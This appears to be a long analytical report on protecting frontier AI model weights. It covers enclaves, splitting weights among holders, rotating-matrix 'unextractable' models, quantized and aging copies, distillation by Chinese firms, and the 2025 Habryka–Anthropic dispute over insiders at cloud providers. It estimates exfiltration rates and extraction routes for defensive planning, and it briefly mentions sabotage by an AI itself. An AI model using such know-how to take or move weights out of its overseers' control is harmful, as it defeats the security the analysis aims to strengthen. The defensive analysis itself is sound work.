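Despite these attacks, confidential computing is still a serious obstacle to an attacker who has only broken into the operating system over a network, provided the hardware is up to date. It reduces a holder's p_i most against remote attackers and least against the holder's own technicians.

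### What frontier developers use

Developers have published little about whether their frontier models run inside enclaves. Suitable hardware is on the market, but in September 2025 *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had H100s with confidential computing in production, and that no cloud company offered the newer B100 in this mode. By August 2026, researchers were measuring the performance of confidential computing on Blackwell processors.

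Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles and does not claim that Claude runs this way. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, online by December 2025, predicted with about 70 percent confidence that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch such systems by mid-2027. This is one person's forecast, but it suggests that neither company had a public system of this kind at the time. The existence of the technology does not prove that a holder cannot read its copy. The developer would have to show which machines run inside enclaves, who controls the keys, and whether an ordinary copy remains elsewhere.

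### Pieces of a model

Encrypting a file already divides what the thief needs into two parts, the file and the key. A developer could also divide the weights themselves among several organizations. If a thief needs every piece, the probabilities multiply. Three independent pieces, each with a 10 percent chance of theft, give

P = 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

Three complete copies with the same individual risks give 27.1 percent. P is at least the largest p_i for complete copies, but at most the smallest p_i when every piece is necessary, so the weights are then at least as secure as the *strongest* holder. Dependence between holders also has the opposite effect, since a flaw that exposes all three pieces together can raise P to as much as 10 percent. Most large models already run in pieces on many processors, but this gives little protection if the same administrator can reach them all.

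Backup copies and the passage of time weaken the result further. If the developer keeps two copies of each piece in case one fails, and the six thefts are independent, P rises from 0.1 to about 0.7 percent. A thief can also collect the pieces over several years. If each piece has a 10 percent chance of being stolen each year, it has a 41 percent chance of being stolen within five years, and the chance that all three are stolen in that time is 6.9 percent.

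The thief may not need every piece, either. Many frontier models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. RAND warns that a portion of such a model, for example 25 percent, might provide dangerous capabilities. It is unclear to RAND whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be useful to a thief. These are cautious judgments, not experimental results, and RAND does not suggest that every quarter of the weights would work. The table shows the worst case, in which any quarter is enough.

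| Arrangement (each copy or piece has an independent 10% risk) | Chance that a thief gets enough |
|---|---|
| One complete copy | 10% |
| Three complete copies | 27.1% |
| Three pieces, all needed | 0.1% |
| Four equal pieces, any one enough | 34.4% |
| Ten equal pieces, any three enough | 7.0% |

Splitting a model into four pieces would then be worse than giving one organization the whole model, because each quarter would be as dangerous as a complete copy. Splitting it into ten would be only slightly better than giving out a single complete copy. How a developer cuts the model probably matters as much as the number of pieces. Consecutive layers alone are likely to be much less useful than a selection of experts together with the parts that all experts share.

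RAND discusses how much data authorized researchers should be able to take out of a protected system. One example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief who compressed a one-terabyte model to a quarter of its size would need almost 18 years to remove a quarter of the compressed weights. Another example allows each researcher one gigabyte a month, with up to 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all of them could remove the same amount in about five weeks. RAND also suggests an overall cap of 1 percent of the weights a year, which would prevent this. Developers need to limit the total across all accounts because modest individual allowances can add up to a usable fragment.

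### A model that no participant can assemble

Researchers have recently tried to stop a thief from collecting pieces of a model over time. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed models that many participants train and run together, but that no group of them can extract in usable form with less computing power than training from scratch would take. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research developed a way to do this in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026).

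Each participant runs one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and passes the results to the next. An attacker who controls a few machines is unlikely to hold every stage at once, but could leave and rejoin under new names until it has seen them all. To prevent this, the system keeps changing the weights on both sides of each boundary. If V is the last set of weights in one stage and U the first set in the next, the system chooses a random invertible matrix M and makes two replacements:

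V becomes VM, and U becomes M⁻¹U

The changes cancel, because VM × M⁻¹U = VU, so the model gives the same answers as before. The participants then discard M. To use single numbers instead of matrices, suppose V is 6 and U is 2, so their product is 12. If M is 3, V becomes 18 and U becomes 2/3, and the product is still 12. A thief who combines the old 6 with the new 2/3 gets 4 instead of 12.

Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects a matching set within T changes as roughly (T − 2)(3aR)^S, where a is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. Suppose there are ten stages with five copies each, the system changes the weights every 30 seconds, and the attacker has 1 percent of the machines. The formula gives the attacker about a 0.6 percent chance of success over a year. If the attacker's share doubles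 to 2 percent, the estimate rises by a factor of 1,024 and success within the year is almost certain. The protection depends heavily on keeping any one attacker's share small, which is hard if participants can hide who they are.

The team tested the method on two language models, one with half a billion parameters and one with about one billion. After 10,000 changes, the models performed almost exactly as before. With a change every 30 seconds, the larger model took about 3 percent longer to answer and used about 10 percent more GPU memory. The team then joined mismatched pieces and tried to repair the resulting model with further training. This took at least 60 percent of the computing power needed to train an equally good model from scratch.

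A saving of up to 40 percent would still be valuable to someone who wanted a frontier model, and it falls short of the standard in the 2024 proposal. An attacker who saw the same input pass through the model at two different times might also realign the pieces with little computation, though Long and colleagues consider this impractical to arrange and easy to prevent. They simulated all their experiments on a single machine, with models far smaller than a frontier model. They assumed that most participants were honest and did not test attacks that infer secrets from a machine's timing or memory use.

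Splitting a model across distant machines also makes it slow. Long and colleagues cite earlier systems that reached about six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that splitting a model makes it less safe too, because nobody can fully inspect its weights or easily shut it down.

If a developer already has a complete model, the method would protect only the pieces it gives to partners. P would still be at least the developer's own p_i, because a thief could steal the complete model from the developer.

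## Compressed and older copies that still run

A fragment of a model may be useless alone, but a compressed copy contains the whole model in less precise form, and an older copy runs as well as it did when it was released. Holders who have only such copies may need less protection, depending on how much ability compression destroys and how soon other people can get the same ability without stealing it.

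### What quantization does

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, shrinks the file to 1 terabyte at 8 bits, half a terabyte at 4 and a quarter at 2. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the weights in a group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the 16 values can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2.

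Real files are larger than this arithmetic suggests, because they also contain the scales and often keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including R1, which has 671 billion weights and takes up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits. The paper's "4-bit" copy of R1 averages 4.82 bits per weight and takes up 377 gigabytes. It fits on one ordinary server with eight AI processors, but the 8-bit version is too large.

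Anyone who has the full weights can make a compressed copy without the developer's help, and usually without retraining. People also do serious work with these copies. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, relied on public 4-bit copies of R1's sister model V3 and of a trillion-weight model because the copies fit in the available memory.

### What a compressed model loses

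Zhao and colleagues compared compressed DeepSeek models with 8-bit versions on the same tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for R1 and V3-0324, a version of V3.

| Test | R1, 8-bit | R1, 4-bit | R1, 2-bit (dynamic) | V3-0324, 8-bit | V3-0324, 2-bit (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.5 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 31.3 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 69.6 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 46.8 |
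| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.2 | 62.4 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 37.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.0 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 85.6 |

Across all nine tests, R1 lost 0.7 percent of its average score at 4 bits. It lost only 0.9 percent with a dynamic 2-bit method, which spends more bits on the layers that need them and averages 2.7 bits per weight. With a standard 2-bit method, V3-0324 lost 14.7 percent of its average score and almost half its score in competition mathematics. Some of this difference may come from the models, but the method clearly matters a great deal at so few bits.

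More recent measurements at 8 and 4 bits are consistent with the earlier ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models released in November. It reports that at 8 bits the largest model, with 375 billion weights, stays within 0.7 points of its 16-bit version on every benchmark. At 4 bits it loses 0.6 points on average, and a model with 32 billion weights loses 1.1. The tests used short inputs, so they do not show how the compressed models handle very long documents.

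*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, found almost no loss at 4 bits even on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Long tasks like these could be more fragile under compression because they require many correct steps in a row. One model scored 71.10 percent at 16 bits and 71.07 percent at 4, and the other scored 52.20 percent at both. On Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a computer's command line, one model gained about two points from compression and the other lost about two. These differences are probably mostly chance, since they go in opposite directions.

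Small models lose more performance than large ones when compressed. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how much of its performance above random guessing each model kept. A model with 14 billion weights kept all of it at 8 bits per weight, 98 percent at 4, 88 percent at 3 and 8 percent at 2. One with 0.6 billion weights kept only 71 percent at 4 bits. At 3 bits, the larger model lost more of its knowledge and reasoning than of its common sense. The method mattered here too. The median loss in going from 4 bits to 3 was 44 percentage points with simple rounding and 6 with the best method tested.

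An average score can hide losses in the abilities that matter to a thief. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that compressing a model with 8 billion weights from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight lowered its score by 1.3 points on a knowledge test and 3.8 on school mathematics. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), which collects results for models of 9 to 20 billion weights, found a similar gap, with 4-bit copies losing 0.4 to 1.4 points on the knowledge test and up to about 4 on the mathematics.

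Compression can also make a model produce longer reasoning. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found that compressing a model with 30 billion weights to 4 bits mostly lowered its scores on reasoning tests by less than four points, but lengthened its reasoning by 4 to 43 percent, depending on the method. At 3 bits, its reasoning was 19 to 60 percent longer. A thief with a compressed copy therefore needs somewhat more computing time per answer, which may offset part of the benefit of the smaller file.

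At 2 bits, some models get stuck in loops or hit their length limit before they reach an answer. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found this effect mild in a model with 32 billion weights and much stronger in one with 8 billion. Extra training can prevent much of the damage. In *ThinkBit* (2026), a 2-bit model with 14 billion weights scored 94.8 percent on a mathematics test, while a larger published 2-bit copy of the same model scored 85.2 percent. However, a longer training run on reasoning examples lowered the model's score on a programming test from 65.2 to 59.8 percent.

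### Whether a holder of a compressed copy needs less security

RAND anticipated most of this in 2024. It advises developers who limit how much data can leave a protected system to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, even if the system stores more. It also advises them to treat the effective size of the weights as at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, and preferably smaller still.

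A tenfold reduction in size is easy to reach. A thief who takes 4 of every 16 bits needs 500 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte model. If a quarter of the weights is also enough, as RAND fears for some designs, the thief needs only 125 gigabytes, one sixteenth of the original. Under a limit of 1 percent of the full size per year, or 20 gigabytes, the theft would take just over six years. If the developer instead set the limit at 1 percent of an effective size of 200 gigabytes, or 2 gigabytes per year, it would take more than 60 years.

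An 8-bit or 4-bit copy of a large model needs the same protection as the original. The thief loses perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the model's ability but gets a smaller file that runs on less hardware. In the earlier example of criminals who rob a poorly defended customer, if the copy is worth 2 percent less, their expected gain falls from $3 million to $2.92 million. But if the smaller file raises their chance of success from 20 to 21 percent, the gain rises to about $3.12 million, which makes the compressed copy the better target. People have already wanted one such copy, Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in quantized form.

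A developer could give a holder with weak security a copy so compressed that a thief would gain little from it, but only if the holder has a narrow task that the damaged model can still do. For other paying customers, a copy good enough to use would also be useful to a thief. The developer would have to test the dangerous abilities of the particular copy it hands over, because two copies with the same number of bits can differ enormously. It would also need to allow for a thief repairing some of the damage with further training.

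A full-precision copy is probably still worth more to a rival that wants to build on the model, since later training can use the detail that compression removes. This justifies guarding the original especially well, but it doesn't justify weaker protection for the compressed copy.

### How a copy loses value with age

Newer models reduce what a thief can earn from an old one. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a stolen copy only saves the thief the price of buying equally good answers, its value should fall about as fast, halving roughly every 3.2 months.

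A copy may keep its value longer if the thief learns something from the weights or cannot buy access. If a copy's value halves every six months, one worth $20 million to criminals at release is worth $10 million after six months and $5 million after a year. In the earlier example, the criminals had a 20 percent chance of robbing the customer and an expected cost of $1 million, including punishment. They break even when the copy is worth $5 million, so after a year they would have no reason to try. The rival with an engineer inside the cloud company, for whom the copy was worth $100 million at release, would lose interest after about 16 months.

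The danger of a copy does not decline in this way. Danger here means the harm a theft makes possible beyond what people could do without it. If a model can find and exploit software flaws that no freely available model can, an attacker who steals it after six months gains as much ability as one who stole it on the first day. The danger of the theft disappears only when an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can do the same. The ability is still just as dangerous then, but guarding the old copy no longer keeps it from anyone.

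Suppose a copy of a closed model loses half its value every six months but stays just as dangerous until an open model matches it. If the match comes after seven months, the copy will have lost 55 percent of its value just before then. If it takes two years, the copy will have lost about 94 percent. A holder that sets its security budget by the model's price would therefore relax its security too early.

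### How soon open models catch up

Estimates of the delay depend on which abilities they measure. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with an estimate of three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September 2026 and six to seven months for cyber abilities in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the British government's AI institute put the delay in cyber abilities at four to seven months.

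The delay appears longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Open models may do better on public benchmarks partly because their developers trained them with those questions in mind. If so, the private figure is the safer guide to how long a stolen copy stays dangerous, at least for abilities that resemble those in the tests.

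OpenAI's o3, the model whose weights went to Los Alamos in briefcases, is one example. OpenAI released it in April 2025, and Epoch AI gives it an index score of 147.3. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scores 148.2. The margins of error are much wider than the difference, but since early 2026 anyone has been able to download a model with roughly o3's general abilities. A thief would now want the copy on Venado mainly for something that open models lack, such as further training on secret data, if the laboratory gave it any.

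Models with equal index scores can still differ in ability in particular fields, so a copy stays dangerous until open models match the last of its dangerous abilities. In some fields, open models are already very capable. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases. A thief therefore does not need last year's closed model for this kind of attack.

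Age also limits how long a holder's poor security matters. If a holder has a constant 10 percent chance per year of having its copy stolen, the chance of a theft in the first seven months, while the copy in the example is dangerous, is 6 percent. If the developer withholds the copy until three months after release, this falls to 3.5 percent, and if it waits until an open model has caught up, a theft adds almost no danger. A developer could therefore offer older models to customers with poor security, though customers are least eager to buy these.

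### Versions that matter more than the newest public model

The estimates above compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. A developer may also hold stronger models that it uses only internally or offers to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Open models are further behind those models, so a stolen copy stays dangerous for longer. A model that a developer held back because of what it could do can be more dangerous than the newest public model, even if it is older.

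Developers also keep versions without safety training. A model usually learns to refuse harmful requests late in training, so an earlier checkpoint may answer them. Developers may also train a version that refuses nothing to test how much the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Such a version is particularly useful to a thief who lacks the staff to retrain a large model. It matters less to a foreign intelligence service or a rival AI company, which could remove the safety training from an ordinary copy.

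These versions usually have no customers, and a cloud company that serves only the public model does not need them, so they are likely to be on the developer's research systems, where many people may work with them. An outside organization that tests models for dangerous abilities might also receive a copy. It would then be a more critical holder than an equally secure cloud company, even if it had the copy for only a few weeks.

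Retired models pose a different problem because they can remain in storage for decades. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on, which might include some stronger or less restricted than any it sold. Deleting old weights would remove the risk of theft, but a developer with such a commitment has ruled out deleting them.

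A retired model can be stored very securely. It no longer serves requests from the public, so the developer can encrypt it, disconnect it from every network and keep the key elsewhere. The exception for production use that complicates RAND's highest security level does not apply. Neglect is the greater danger, because nobody works with the model every day and would notice a missing backup or a former employee who still had access.

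When a developer retires a model, it can keep its own copy and require cloud companies and customers to delete theirs, which removes their p_i from the total. But it may be unable to confirm that they deleted every backup, so the number of remaining copies is less certain for older and more widely shared models.

### Distillation as an alternative to theft

An attacker may not need a copy of the weights. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, which requires only access to the public interface. US agencies now consider distillation a major way Chinese companies acquire American AI capabilities.

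In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly hid their identity behind resellers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of the firms' strategy and has greatly shortened their development times and reduced their costs. Moonshot AI allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

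Some details of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on September 29, 2025. R1 came out in early 2025, before several of the listed models existed. Later versions of the DeepSeek models might explain part of this, but not the advisory's dates. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The claim that large-scale distillation takes place is more credible than any precise account of how much it contributed to each model.

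Distillation also gives an attacker less than theft does. A stolen copy has all of the model's abilities, including those its developer blocks in public. A distilled model learns only from the answers its makers collect, and they still need their own model and the hardware to train it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote only that such models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

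The developer can also act against distillation while it is under way. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. None of these measures works against a thief who runs the weights privately.

How much a weak holder adds then depends on what the attacker could get anyway. Suppose that the attacker has a probability b of obtaining an equally useful model by distillation or download within the year, and that a holder's compromise probability p is independent of this. The holder raises the attacker's chance of getting the ability by

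(1 − b) × p

If p is 10 percent, the holder adds 10 percentage points when the attacker has no alternative, but only 2 points when b is 80 percent. The formula understates the advantage of theft because it ignores time. A thief has the model at once, while a distiller may need months. If open models will soon match a public model, a weak holder mainly lets the attacker start earlier. If outsiders cannot query an internal model, they cannot distill it, so b is close to zero and the holder adds nearly its full p.

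Most criminal groups, unlike the companies the agencies named, could not distill a frontier model, but they can download a distilled one if a company publishes its weights. The safeguards may not survive, since anyone can remove them from an open model. Distillation may therefore be one reason closed models lose their lead within months. If developers stop distillation, open models would probably fall further behind, and each closed copy would stay dangerous for longer.

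Holders of weights can also make distillation easier. The agencies list cloud providers and resellers among the routes that the Chinese firms used. A cloud company that serves a model has its own customers and its own rules for checking them. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes monitoring that adds up suspicious queries across all users and blocks those that look like distillation. When a model runs on a customer's own premises, though, the developer may not see the queries. A holder that never loses the weights could still let a competitor collect millions of the model's answers, without any change in p_i.

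## When a developer's security level stops describing real protection

A developer usually states one security level for itself, but its model's weights may also be stored in other companies' data centers. Whether the stated level holds there depends on how the developer defined it and on what those companies do. A November 2025 dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard raised both issues, and the participants sometimes conflated them.

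### RAND's demands on third parties

RAND grades the protection of the weights rather than the company that trained them, so its security levels apply wherever the weights are. At SL2, the controls cover every copy on the organization's network, including a research group's working copy and the copy that serves customers. An organization therefore cannot claim SL2 if only its best-protected server meets the standard.

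At SL3, RAND requires suppliers with access to match the organization's own security and bars third-party services from accessing the weights at all. This ban probably isn't meant to cover every cloud provider, because RAND judges at SL4 that standard cloud service is probably not feasible, and it would have no reason to add this if SL3 had already excluded the cloud. The ban is more likely meant for outside tools, such as a monitoring service connected to the systems where a developer stores weights. On this reading, a cloud company that hosts the model is a supplier with access and must match the developer's security.

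On this reading, a developer whose cloud company is at SL2 cannot claim SL3 for a model that runs there, however secure its own offices are. A claim of SL4 for a model sold through an ordinary cloud service also deserves suspicion, and the developer would need to explain what special arrangement it has with the cloud company.

### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's levels resemble RAND's in name, but Anthropic defines them itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reprints the version of the ASL-3 Security Standard that later came into dispute. In it, the company committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees,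 and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. States that specifically target Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

Anthropic promised strong controls only against basic insiders, whom a footnote defined as those without access to systems that process model weights. That promise excluded sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access to such systems or can request it for a limited time. RAND makes protection against insiders a main goal of SL3, so ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3.

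The exclusion dates from May 14, 2025. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote, but it came in the same month as the first model released under ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger at this level was that an unguarded model would help large numbers of people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompting technique that defeats the model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. The other danger it considered, sabotage by the AI itself, generally did not depend on theft.

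The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because a single insider can leak a model to everyone without safeguards. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked Miqu this way.

Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard's criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Its May 2025 report states that partners must have "equivalent security controls", including multifactor authentication, protections against insider threats, audit logs, penetration tests and approval of access. Anthropic's promise, like RAND's, therefore covered the weights wherever they were.

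The same report lists six routes of attack. One includes attacks on cloud providers, and another covers physical attacks, with Anthropic's offices and employees as the examples. None of the six covers theft by the cloud provider itself.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this omission left Anthropic short of its promise. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, begins from the premise that a company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. This is the weak form of the weakest-holder claim, and the rest of the argument applies it to Claude:

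1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These companies do not fit the exemption for about ten state-level groups either. They would not need new software flaws to attack machines they own, and a list that included every company of their ability would probably be longer than ten.
2. Amazon and Google offer Claude in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. The weights therefore go to a large number of data centers.
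3. These are probably ordinary data centers. Anthropic is unlikely to have its own cameras there, or entry logs that the host cannot alter.
4. If a senior executive approved, the host's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access. It could make small changes to the entry logs, for example, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of Claude loaded on a different machine.
5. A competent team with such access could extract the weights from a machine running the model. Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs describes what would make this much harder, and most of those measures are not standard practice in data centers.
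6. Anthropic is therefore probably in breach of its policy.

Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised one thing and done another, but did not consider the decision to share the weights especially reckless. In a postscript, Habryka also suspected, though without confidence, that Microsoft's data centers are less secure than Amazon's or Google's, which might put the weights within reach of many more attackers.

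Habryka also thought a theft was unlikely. Habryka gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider it worth the risk to try to take a competitor's weights in this way within a year. That year ended in November 2026 with no publicly known attempt. This is weak evidence either way, because Habryka already expected no attempt, and a successful one might have stayed secret.

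Several people found even 6 percent too high. Karnofsky doubted that these companies have executive-approved teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would agree to such a plan before AI becomes far more capable. Another critic said the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could put executives in prison. Habryka replied that executives under pressure do sometimes commit felonies, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and gave an example of how the theft might pay off. In it, 30 percent of a company's market value depends on having the best model, stolen weights make this 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. The theft is then worth 3 percent of the company's value, so it pays off if getting caught would cost less than 30 percent. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which matters to the executives who would have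 to order the theft.

### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with its executives' support, and accepted that Anthropic would be in compliance if so. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

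Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise replied that the May exclusion put the threat out of scope. This is compatible with Clinton's first answer, because a company can apply its standard in every data center and still exclude the same kind of attacker from it everywhere. But the exclusion covers a cloud company's executives only if they are insiders, and the rest of the exchange was mostly about whether they are.

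Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. If the term included the staff of any organization that receives the weights, Anthropic could, without breaching its policy, send an unencrypted copy to the head of a rival company in return for a promise not to use it. Karnofsky thought the broader meaning was natural, because people with authorized access pose similar problems wherever they work, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Another commenter searched RAND's report and found that it almost always uses employees to illustrate insider threats, though one passage presents them as only one example of insiders.

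Habryka estimated that the broad meaning put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the standard, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in this group. Habryka answered that the policy's definition concerned access to *systems that process* the weights, which many data center managers have without being authorized to see the weights themselves.

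Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights and did not know why the policy was worded differently. If only authorized people count as sophisticated insiders, a data center manager without authorization is again an ordinary attacker, whom Anthropic had promised to stop. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who have physical access but no authorization. He added that the judgment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be that well protected, and the exchange ended there.

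### Evidence about wording and evidence about security

Habryka had the better case on the wording. The footnote that excludes sophisticated insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the changelog justifies the exclusion by the small number of employees who could steal a model. Neither the wording nor the reason fits executives of another company. But even if the promise covers those executives, they wouldn't necessarily succeed in stealing a model.

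The evidence on security was thin on both sides. Nobody outside the companies knew how the machines that run Claude were set up. Habryka inferred their weakness from ordinary practice and from the timing and framing of Anthropic's paper on confidential computing. The paper is only modest evidence, because a company may recommend better protection for the future while already having some of it. Clinton was in a position to know, but his assurance contained nothing an outsider could check.

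One participant offered a more specific defense, that Amazon's Nitro system, which runs its cloud servers, gives no Amazon employee a way to read a customer's data, whatever that employee's privileges. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in it. Physical access to a server is therefore very different from access to the data it is processing. Habryka replied that attacks requiring physical access have a long history. The TEE.fail attack on Intel and AMD enclaves, disclosed a month earlier, supports this general point, though it is not an attack on Nitro. A design that keeps out individual technicians also may not keep out the attacker in Habryka's argument, the company that builds the hardware and can change it.

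Another participant pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over the account of someone who already has access, so the weights could be at risk even if the cloud company is honest. If Anthropic's defenses do not stop a large group of insiders, they may not stop an outsider who has taken over one insider's account, even though they were plainly meant to stop organized crime. Anthropic does require a second person to approve access to the weights, which makes a single hacked account less useful.

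### The policy now in force

Habryka proposed three possible changes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for the major cloud companies, a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification. He also said he had come to doubt that such detailed commitments were a good idea.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, removing the disputed wording without settling what it had meant. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2.

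| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main security promise | High protection against the attackers in scope | Keep or improve the existing ASL-3 protections |
| Attackers | Lists of groups in and out of scope | No such lists; recommendations for the whole industry name attackers for each level of AI ability |
| Insiders | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope | Protection against insiders with maximum access, up to the chief executive, recommended for the industry once AI can automate research |
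| Partners' data centers | Anthropic documents how its models meet the criteria there | No equivalent requirement; an Anthropic officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy |

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that the world might be less safe if one careful developer paused while others went ahead. For AI that can replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it does not promise to reach that level itself regardless of what its competitors do.

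Under the recommendations for automated research, companies subject to a credible industry safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. This matters for Habryka's scenario because, if Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer could follow the recommendation without any defense against them. The developer would then rely on the cloud companies' promises instead of a technical barrier, which may be reasonable but is a different kind of protection.

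Some lists of attackers remain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on weight security. According to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ASL-3 protections are still aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, and still exclude sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. It also expects weights to become harder to protect as it takes on computing power from providers whose security is unevenly developed. Anthropic thus acknowledges that protecting the weights depends on more than its own security, though this does not show that any provider fell below ASL-3.

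### How much of the risk the developer's level describes

Suppose that a developer has a 1 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a year and its only partner has a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 10.9 percent. If the developer then spends heavily to make its own systems ten times safer, the combined risk falls only to 10.1 percent. The developer might announce a higher security level, which would be accurate for its own systems, but the weights would be almost as likely to be stolen as before.

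A simple test is what share of the total risk comes from the developer. This share is easiest to calculate from hazards, the rates introduced earlier, because the hazards of independent risks can be added together. The table applies the test to three invented pairs.

| Developer's risk | Partner's risk | Combined risk | Developer's share of the hazard | Combined risk if the developer cuts its own risk tenfold | Combined risk if the partner does so instead |
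|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 9% | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.8% | 50% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 10.9% | 91% | 2.0% | 10.1% |

If anyone who can steal the weights from the better-defended holder can also steal them from the other, the first pair's combined risk stays at 10 percent despite the developer's improvement.

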